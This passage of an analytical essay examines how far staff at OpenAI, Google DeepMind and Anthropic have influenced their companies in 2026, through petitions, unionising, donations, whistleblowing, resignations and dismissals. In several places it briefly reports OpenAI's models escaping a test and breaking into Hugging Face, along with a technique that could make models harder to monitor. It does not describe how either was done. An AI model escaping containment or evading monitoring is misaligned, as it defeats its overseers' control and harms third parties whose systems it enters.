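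The signatories had little to bargain with because they asked without threatening to resign. The hundred or so at OpenAI were just over 2 percent of its staff, whereas 97 percent had threatened to leave in November 2023, and managers could not tell which valuable employees were among the anonymous half. Seniority made no visible difference either. Google signed the deal despite the later letter against classified work, whose signatories included some of its directors and vice presidents. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had written publicly that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution, but he stayed silent about the deal, as Lovely pointed out.

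Google also risked more by yielding to its employees in 2026 than it had in 2018. It lost one contract when it left Maven. By the time it signed the new agreement, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, so Google had reason to fear retaliation as well as lost revenue.

### The union at DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff began organising after Alphabet removed its pledge on weapons, and in May 2026 they voted to unionise, the first time staff at a frontier AI company had done so. The vote did not oblige Google to recognise the union. The organisers wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to hurt people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also intend to demand that Google end its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, according to Bot Mutiny.

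The organisers told the Guardian that they might hold "research strikes" if Google refused. Staff would stop doing work likely to improve important products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model, but continue making minor updates so that nobody noticed. This is a clever response to the 2024 dismissals, since Google can't easily fire strikers it can't identify. It would also slow Gemini's improvement, the harm that matters most to the company, while strikers kept their salaries.

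Secrecy also weakens the tactic. A strike puts pressure on managers only if they believe work will speed up again once they yield, and they can't know that if the strike looks like an ordinary slow month. The union would have to announce the strike while its members hid their part in it. British law makes this awkward because it protects strikers only if their union has balloted its members and given the employer notice.

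Talks about voluntary recognition went badly. An official of the Communication Workers Union said managers had left the matter to the personnel department, which treated it as box-ticking. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 12 November the union and another, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind Google.

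By 1 December the ballot had still not taken place. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article sympathetic to the organisers, wrote that the union would represent 1,200 staff, while Bot Mutiny's figure was 1,000. The organisers hoped that more than half of those staff would vote.

Even if the unions win recognition, they may not gain a say over the contracts. According to Steinhorn, management's legal position is that staff may negotiate over issues like hours and holiday pay, but not over which customers or technologies they work on. If that is right, recognition would give DeepMind's employees a formal right to bargain only over things they did not organise for. They would have to threaten to withhold their work to gain influence over the contracts. Some of them have scarce skills, and Steinhorn reported that DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it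 has had no layoffs in years. But a former researcher who supports the union told Steinhorn that a strike was not close.

The most concrete concession so far concerns the right to criticise Google. DeepMind's contracts barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Two researchers resigned in October over its military work, and colleagues then checked their own contracts for the clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By 5 November Google had agreed to drop the restriction for new employees, and by December it was looking at changing existing contracts. The concession costs Google no revenue. It may also owe more to a resignation than to the union, since Steinhorn gave most of the credit to one of the two researchers, who campaigned publicly after resigning.

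Google made another concession in November that owed little to its staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

### Brockman's second $25 million

The best-documented success for staff in 2026 concerned a political donation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it began in August 2025 as the centre of a $100 million network to support politicians friendly to AI, and that its main backers included Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group says it favours federal rules for AI and opposes rules that would stifle innovation.

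The group announced that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The first half arrived. In February 2026 the group told the New York Times that the second half should arrive by the end of March, but it did not come in that quarter or the next, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Meanwhile the group was spending heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by their leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's connection to the group, one employee told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid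 about Leading the Future*.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of the company's public answer on 1 June. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside group spoke for OpenAI. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, said he was happy with the statement. Another researcher pointed out that staff could now show it to people in Congress.

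Transformer found that the statement left out a good deal, including that Lehane had advised on setting up the network. The head of an affiliated group had also written in May that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied this. The employees had won a public statement but had no way to check whether it was complete.

About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how the group reflected on OpenAI and distracted people there. He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times made the message public on 30 September.

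The reversal therefore looked like an autumn decision, though Brockman had made it by June. Later events could not have caused it, but they may have discouraged him from changing his mind again. In July, OpenAI employees' own donations to a rival fund became public, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money.

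The missed payment is harder to explain as a victory for the staff, because the second $25 million was due by the end of March, before the meeting in May. Brockman may already have had doubts, and he said in an interview that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. By then the public had also turned sharply against AI and data centres. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, described any association with the group as almost poisonous.

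The best evidence that the staff had influence is that Brockman cited the distraction as a reason in a message to colleagues, though he could be expected to say that to them. The staff probably made a reversal considerably more likely, but a reversal was never a remote possibility.

OpenAI gave up nothing, and the Brockmans kept $25 million. The decision did little to restrain Leading the Future, which still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Bores had lost the primary earlier that month.

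### Employees' own donations and the state bills

Some employees also gave their own money to political groups. Seven people at OpenAI gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules. Fearn (2026) found in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that $200,000 of this came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 in all, including $200,000 to a fund supporting Bores, and told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste without rules to hold companies accountable.

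These are large gifts for an individual, but Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of Leading the Future's total. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC, another fund on the same side as Guardrails Alliance.

Employees' political donations are weak evidence of staff influence at Anthropic, because the company gave $20 million to an organisation tied to Public First and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) described Anthropic's workers as in step with their executives, while OpenAI's largest employee donors opposed its president, Brockman. The OpenAI employees' public opposition shows independence and is some evidence that they do not fear punishment, but it does not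 show that they changed anything at the company.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees told management they were disappointed, and within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support for the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, according to Transformer. This is better evidence of employee influence than the donation, because the company reversed its own policy and gave up a possible legal benefit. But OpenAI also had other reasons to change its position. The first bill was controversial outside the company too, and Lehane hoped that if several states passed similar safety laws, Congress would adopt them as a national standard.

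In September OpenAI endorsed four more bills, this time in California. One would set up a system of independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of these before and attributed the change to a recent jump in what its models could do. By then the legislature had passed all four bills, and they needed only the governor's signature. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them at that stage, since it could no longer shape the text.

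### Pacing the Frontier

Pacing the Frontier has the most impressive list of signatories. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A few days later, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies among the signatories. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

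The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down, reasoning that a company that did so alone would fall too far behind its rivals.

Their employers needed little persuading. Almost eight weeks earlier, on 4 June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. The breach had shaken Altman, who said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The breach, the petition and Altman's support for it all came within about eight days, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the breach or the petition influenced the company.

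Executives may even have influenced employees, rather than the other way around. Executives who want Washington to act are more convincing with the support of 1,300 researchers, and they can endorse a global slowdown without promising to slow their own companies. In September Lehane committed OpenAI to arguing for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. That closely matches what the signatories wanted, but OpenAI has promised only to ask governments to act.

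### Are some researchers nearly as powerful as chief executives?

In the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) made the boldest recent claim for staff influence, concluding that some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. The evidence included Brockman's reversal and OpenAI's new positions on state bills, for which researchers and other employees claimed part of the credit. Researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

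If the investor is right, much of the researchers' influence leaves no public record. Someone close to the Trump administration similarly complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. But a White House official called the company an incredible partner, and both had political reasons to say what they did. Curi also noted signs that OpenAI's tolerance had limits, since it had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

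Curi also reported a rival explanation, that OpenAI changed its positions because political hostility to AI had grown, safety incidents had brought more scrutiny, and executives who now thought some regulation was inevitable preferred to shape it. On this view, the company would have changed its positions even if its researchers had said nothing. OpenAI said that it welcomes debate among staff, but that what it sees in its technology ultimately drives its policy.

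Researchers could still have influenced the decision even if that explanation is true. Executives learn what the technology can do largely from researchers, which gives researchers some authority over how the company understands its own models. Lehane's September article relied on an essay in which Pachocki, the chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution". If researchers persuade executives that the models are dangerous and the executives change policy for that reason, the change results from both the danger and the researchers' influence.

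Several kinds of evidence could still help to distinguish the two explanations, and dates are the easiest to check. OpenAI changed sides in Illinois soon after employees complained and before the Hugging Face breach, which supports the view that staff influenced the decision. It endorsed the California bills after the breach, which supports the rival explanation.

A comparison with organisations that faced the same public hostility but had no researchers to lose would also help. Andreessen Horowitz is one, and a group it backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. That suggests hostility alone was not enough to change a company's position, although an investment firm has less to fear from the public than the maker of ChatGPT. Leading the Future has no researchers either, but it endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the bill's co-author, and an affiliate endorsed SB 315.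 It may have been responding to the public, or following OpenAI, in which case the researchers' influence extended beyond their own company.

OpenAI's response fits its employees' wishes better than the public's. Much of the public anger concerned data centres, while the employees' complaints concerned safety rules and Leading the Future. OpenAI moved on safety rules and distanced itself from the group, but it joined a new alliance to resist bans on data centres, Yildirim reported. This pattern is also consistent with OpenAI conceding whatever would hurt its business least, because it cannot grow without data centres.

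The best evidence would be private records from before each decision that show what executives planned to do and whether they discussed losing researchers. The Slack messages in Lovely's second article provide some evidence of this kind. Without more, Curi's conclusion is plausible for OpenAI's position on safety laws in 2026 but unproven for anything else. Influencing the terms of a public debate is also very different from influencing when a company releases a model.

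### Cases that do not fit

Most of the campaigns fit the hypothesis. Staff won on the donation and the Illinois bill, where management gave up little by yielding, and management endorsed a petition it had helped to write. Staff lost over the Israeli contract and the Pentagon agreements. But there are only seven cases, and several fit less well on closer inspection.

Maven is the clearest exception, since staff persuaded Google to give up a government contract. One can defend the hypothesis by saying that the contract was small, which is probably correct. But if every employee victory is taken as proof that the company had little to lose by yielding, the hypothesis cannot be disproved. It is worth keeping only if one estimates beforehand how much the company would lose, for example from the size of the contract and the likelihood of retaliation.

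OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is a problem for the other half of the hypothesis. Altman had publicly sided with the signatories, so management at least half agreed with them, but the signatories still lost. Anthropic's leaders also agreed with their staff, and they refused the Pentagon's terms although this hurt the company considerably. The outcomes seem to have differed because Anthropic's leaders held the view more strongly. Partial agreement helps staff when a decision is nearly balanced, but it doesn't outweigh a large contract. Anthropic's refusal is also weak evidence of staff influence, because Amodei had set the limits himself, though researchers who would have objected made it harder to back down.

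The DeepMind union seems to have met resistance over letting staff refuse military projects, although Google could easily accommodate a few refusals by giving the work to others. The likely explanation is that the organisers want a right to refuse, rather than permission case by case. A right would bind Google in every future dispute, including those over contracts far larger than today's, so Google could expect to lose much more from it than from the first few refusals.

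Staff have so far been better at changing particular decisions than at gaining lasting power over later ones, and their victories have all been reversible. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons after about seven years. Brockman says he has no plans to donate "at this time", and OpenAI can oppose the next state bill. Google agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but the board met only once.

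Lovely expects employees to have considerable influence over military contracts but not over the automation of AI research, which is what their employers want most. The record since 2018 gives little support to the prediction about contracts. Nobody has yet tested the prediction about automation, because none of these campaigns asked a company to delay or cancel a model.

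## Resignation, whistleblowing and dismissal

A petition needs many signatures because a company could easily ignore most of the signatories individually. But an employee who knows something important can sometimes have influence alone by telling someone who can act on it.

### Whom to tell, and what stops people

An employee who sees a danger can take it to management, the board, a regulator or the public. A warning changes a decision only if the listener did not already know about the danger, believes the warning, and has the power and the will to act. Managers can postpone a release the same day, but they often know about the danger already and have decided to go ahead. The public knows the least, but it acts through customers, voters and legislators, which can take years. A regulator can force a company to act, but usually only if the company has broken a rule.

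Directors have authority over the chief executive but get most of their information from the chief executive, so they can learn a lot from a private staff report. Sutskever's memo helped bring about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Few documents by a single employee have had such a large effect, though a staff revolt reversed the dismissal within days.

Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Nearly all of them sign confidentiality terms, which companies need to protect their training recipes but which can also cover bad news about safety. Much of their pay comes in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Because teams keep secrets from one another, an employee may see an alarming test result without knowing whether another team has already fixed the problem. Anyone dismissed for speaking out can no longer see what happens inside the company.

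### What inside information is worth

*How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimated that a typical employee learns about as much from working inside an AI company as they would from seeing two and a half months into the future. Redwood also guessed that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between what an outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows.

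These are one well-placed observer's guesses, but they help show when a warning can matter. Suppose a company will release a dangerous model in four months, and outsiders would learn of the danger in two and a half months even without a warning. A warning now would give them four months to respond instead of one and a half.

| Who might respond | Time needed | Without a warning | With a warning |
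|---|---|---|---|
| A board | One week | In time | In time |
| A regulator with powers to intervene | Three months | Too late | In time |
| A legislature | One year | Too late | Too late |

The warning changes the outcome only for the regulator. The board could have waited, and the legislature needed the warning much earlier than any employee could have given it. If the estimate is right, ordinary inside knowledge lets an employee influence only a fairly narrow set of decisions.

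But the estimate is an average over everything an employee knows, and a whistleblower usually has one particular fact. Some facts, such as an executive's decision to ignore a failed test, would never come out unless someone disclosed them, so "months of foresight" is a poor measure of their value. The estimate also compares employees with an unusually well-informed outsider. Redwood's writer often talks to company staff and hears a lot that is neither widely known nor an important commercial secret. A senator or a city councillor knows much less, so an employee can tell them a great deal without revealing any secrets.

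Resigning lets a person speak more freely but ends their access to new inside information. After a few months, a former employee's forecasts may be little better than those of a good outside forecaster, and their remaining advantages are credibility and knowledge of any facts the company has kept hidden. Employees who stay keep their access and can try to persuade colleagues, as long as they are willing to be careful in public.

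### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn

The clearest case of one person's refusal changing company policy came at OpenAI in 2024. In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, had refused to sign, although his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

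Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of these people from the promise not to criticise it.

OpenAI would very probably have kept the agreements if nobody had exposed them, since it had enforced silence about them for years. Kokotajlo and the people who gave Vox the documents therefore had real influence. Conditions also favoured them, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about the clause, the documents proved that it existed, and OpenAI gave up no revenue by dropping it.

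In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to make four commitments:

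- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee had earned;
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

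The fourth request was the most ambitious because it would have let an employee decide when the company's process had failed. Companies had much less reason to accept it than to drop a clause that embarrassed them.

Ending the exit agreements made it safer for employees to speak after leaving, but didn't give them a reason to stay. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left.

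### Whom the law protects

Legislators have since acted on some of the letter's requests. California's SB 53, the first American state law written for frontier AI companies, came into force in January 2026. Since August 2026, an older European Union directive has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties.

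| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
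| EU AI Act, in force | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of the Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |

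SB 53 protects reports of more than illegal acts, as the letter had asked, but its threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks the company is generally reckless but can't point to a specific danger may not qualify. The law also leaves out most staff. It gives no special protection to an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming, unless managing such risks is part of the job, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal acts.

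The largest developers must also give these safety staff an anonymous way to report, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. These requirements may matter more than the protection against dismissal, because they give directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

The European rules protect far more people. They cover breaches of the Act, so how useful they are depends on what it requires. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a whistleblower could present many safety failures as breaches. Location is a bigger limitation, because the directive works through the national laws of member states and so offers little to a researcher in San Francisco or London. DeepMind's British staff depend on an older national law, which covers dangers to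 health and safety but sets strict conditions on going to the press.

The federal bill would extend protection to contractors and to all American employees, including capability researchers, and it would stop companies from using contracts to make workers waive those rights. Neither the bill nor SB 53 would protect someone who only posts a warning online.

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) described a proposal by Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, to give whistleblowers part of any fine that their reports lead to. The money could offset some of the value of the shares they lose. But they would get nothing for warning about something legal, because a fine requires a violation.

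### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

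Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, set out Coxon's argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would go faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should decide alone whether to continue.

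None of this was secret. In *Scoop* (2026), Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He was mainly reporting what people in the companies believed, though newspapers called him a whistleblower.

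Coxon was easier to believe because he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He had been there for four months, and the shares begin to vest after six. Axios pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with vested stock. Coxon did still own shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial reason not to criticise that company.

His colleagues' response was more unusual than the resignation, and made him hard for Anthropic to dismiss as a disgruntled junior researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Several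 other employees also endorsed Coxon's concerns, according to Curi.

It did not try to. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026), quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The endorsements are good evidence that Anthropic's employees could criticise it openly, but weak evidence that the criticism changed anything there, because the chief executive already accepted most of it.

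Axios counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's resignation after one day, and paddo counted 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many similar ones had not. Timing is probably much of the answer. The public had been reading all summer about the Hugging Face breach, which contributed to Coxon's decision to leave, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

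Within four days, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the debate had joined the same AI legislation. On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators wider access. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all agreed that development needed to slow down.

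Coxon deserves at most part of the credit for this. Anthropic and OpenAI had both already backed coordinated ways to slow development, and Altman's promise on evaluators followed a similar move by Anthropic. Coxon may have led the executives to speak sooner and more plainly. The federal government's position changed less. At the end of September, President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement with the companies that consists of voluntary steps and largely lets them police themselves.

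Coxon's influence is easier to see in New York. On 5 October he testified to the City Council at Menin's request, alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher. He said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI systems, and that this could end in human extinction. The council was considering the payments to whistleblowers, along with rules that would require disclosure about AI tools and outside approval of some systems. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited other current and former staff to come forward, publicly or in confidence.

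OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk and that none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of those was acceptable. Menin called the reply flippant. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control, a standard that OpenAI's staff can now quote to their managers.

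A city council has limited power over companies that operate worldwide, and the recent break-ins by AI agents would have given it reason to hold a hearing even without Coxon. He probably made the hearing more prominent and the companies' absence more embarrassing. Existing law had little to do with his ability to speak. SB 53 might not have covered him, because he worked on pretraining rather than risk management and took his warning to the public.

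### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the week of the hearing, three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI were disputing why the company had fired them. The Wall Street Journal had reported the dismissals on 1 October. On 8 October Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

All three had worked on sensitive subjects. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, and both helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang co-led the programme that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition adopted.

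In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a different explanation for each case:

- Korbak had communicated closely with METR because the investigation required it. There was no precedent for the investigation, and OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on. He had tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. Board members and senior executives knew about the work, he had checked in with his managers, and he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
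- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

They denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own work. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

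Their accounts of the dismissals are brief and consistent. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said he received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni described an exit call in which someone at OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

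OpenAI said that it had acted after a thorough investigation and that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

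Neither account settles the matter. OpenAI has given no specific example of a violation, so outsiders can't judge how serious any violation was. But employers often have legal and privacy reasons to say little about a dismissal, and the examples might be confidential. The researchers gave many more details, and OpenAI could disprove some of these if they were false, but the researchers chose which details to give.

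The two sides may agree about much of what happened. An employee can share something in good faith, as colleagues always have, and still break a written policy. If OpenAI tolerated this behaviour for months and then treated it as grounds for dismissal, it changed the rules in practice. If it warned the three and they carried on, its case is much stronger. The wording and dates of the policies, and how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same things, would help show which side is right.

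SB 53 may not help the three either. It probably covers them because they were safety staff, but METR is not among the recipients it lists for protected reports. They would have to show that a protected report, perhaps one to a manager, contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

OpenAI's answer to the letter's recommendations matters more for the staff who remained than who was right. The three had asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for evaluators, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with the recommendations and said it was still committed to bringing in evaluators. At that point, staff who dealt with METR had the company's support in principle, but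 they had also seen it dismiss METR's main technical contact without publicly explaining what he had done wrong.

A cautious employee would respond by telling evaluators less and consulting a lawyer more often. That would weaken outside scrutiny even if OpenAI kept every promise about access, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. Outsiders would also find this change almost impossible to observe. The three said their former colleagues were already afraid to speak. They were in a position to know, but they also had a reason to emphasise that fear.

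### Whether growth makes companies less tolerant

It is tempting to read the dismissals as what happens when an idealistic laboratory becomes a huge business. There is a good reason to expect large companies to keep more secrets from their own staff. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. Among *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

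1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance of a leak is then 18 percent if 200 people know the secret and 99.5 percent if 5,300 do, which was roughly Anthropic's headcount in September. To get back to 18 percent, the larger company would have to restrict the secret to 200 people, less than 4 percent of its staff. Managers would do this even if they were as tolerant of criticism as before. As a side effect, fewer people could notice a danger, and the company could more easily trace whoever reported it.

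It is less clear whether tolerance has fallen, because OpenAI was already strict when it was small. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, when the company had a fraction of its present staff. Aschenbrenner later gave an account much like Balesni's. He said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive detail. He also said OpenAI had objected to his sending the board a memo about weak security. The exit agreements, which were harsher than anything alleged in 2026, date from the same period or earlier.

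Some restrictions have loosened since then. OpenAI withdrew the exit agreements, and Google has partly lifted DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. Curi described the leading companies' policies on what researchers may post as largely freewheeling, and it is hard to imagine a senior employee in most industries replying as Hubinger did to Coxon. Employees can also gain legal protection as their company grows. Since Anthropic listed its shares, American law has protected employees who report that it has misled shareholders, which could include misleading them about safety.

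The companies seem to have become more relaxed about insiders voicing opinions but remained strict, or perhaps become stricter, about sharing information. A few dismissals at one company can't establish a trend, and OpenAI's recent secrecy may be due as much to the breach and the danger of its models as to its size. But strict rules on information affect some insiders much more than others. Coxon could say that AI might kill everyone without revealing anything confidential. An employee who works with outside evaluators has to share information to do the job, so stricter rules put that employee at risk even when managers welcome criticism.

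## Investors, revenue and employee wealth

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

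Some people who worry about AI had expected listings like this to end whatever influence safety-minded staff still had. Their reasoning, the capital argument, has four steps:

1. Building frontier models takes sums that only large investors can supply.
2. Those investors want growth.
3. Growth conflicts with caution.
4. The people inside the company who urge caution therefore lose.

### Who pays for frontier models

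The claim about money was clearly true while the companies were growing, because they raised more than any group of donors could have given. By Mowshowitz's calculation, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, including $65 billion in one round in May. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that even Google, which can fund DeepMind from a very profitable business, announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI.

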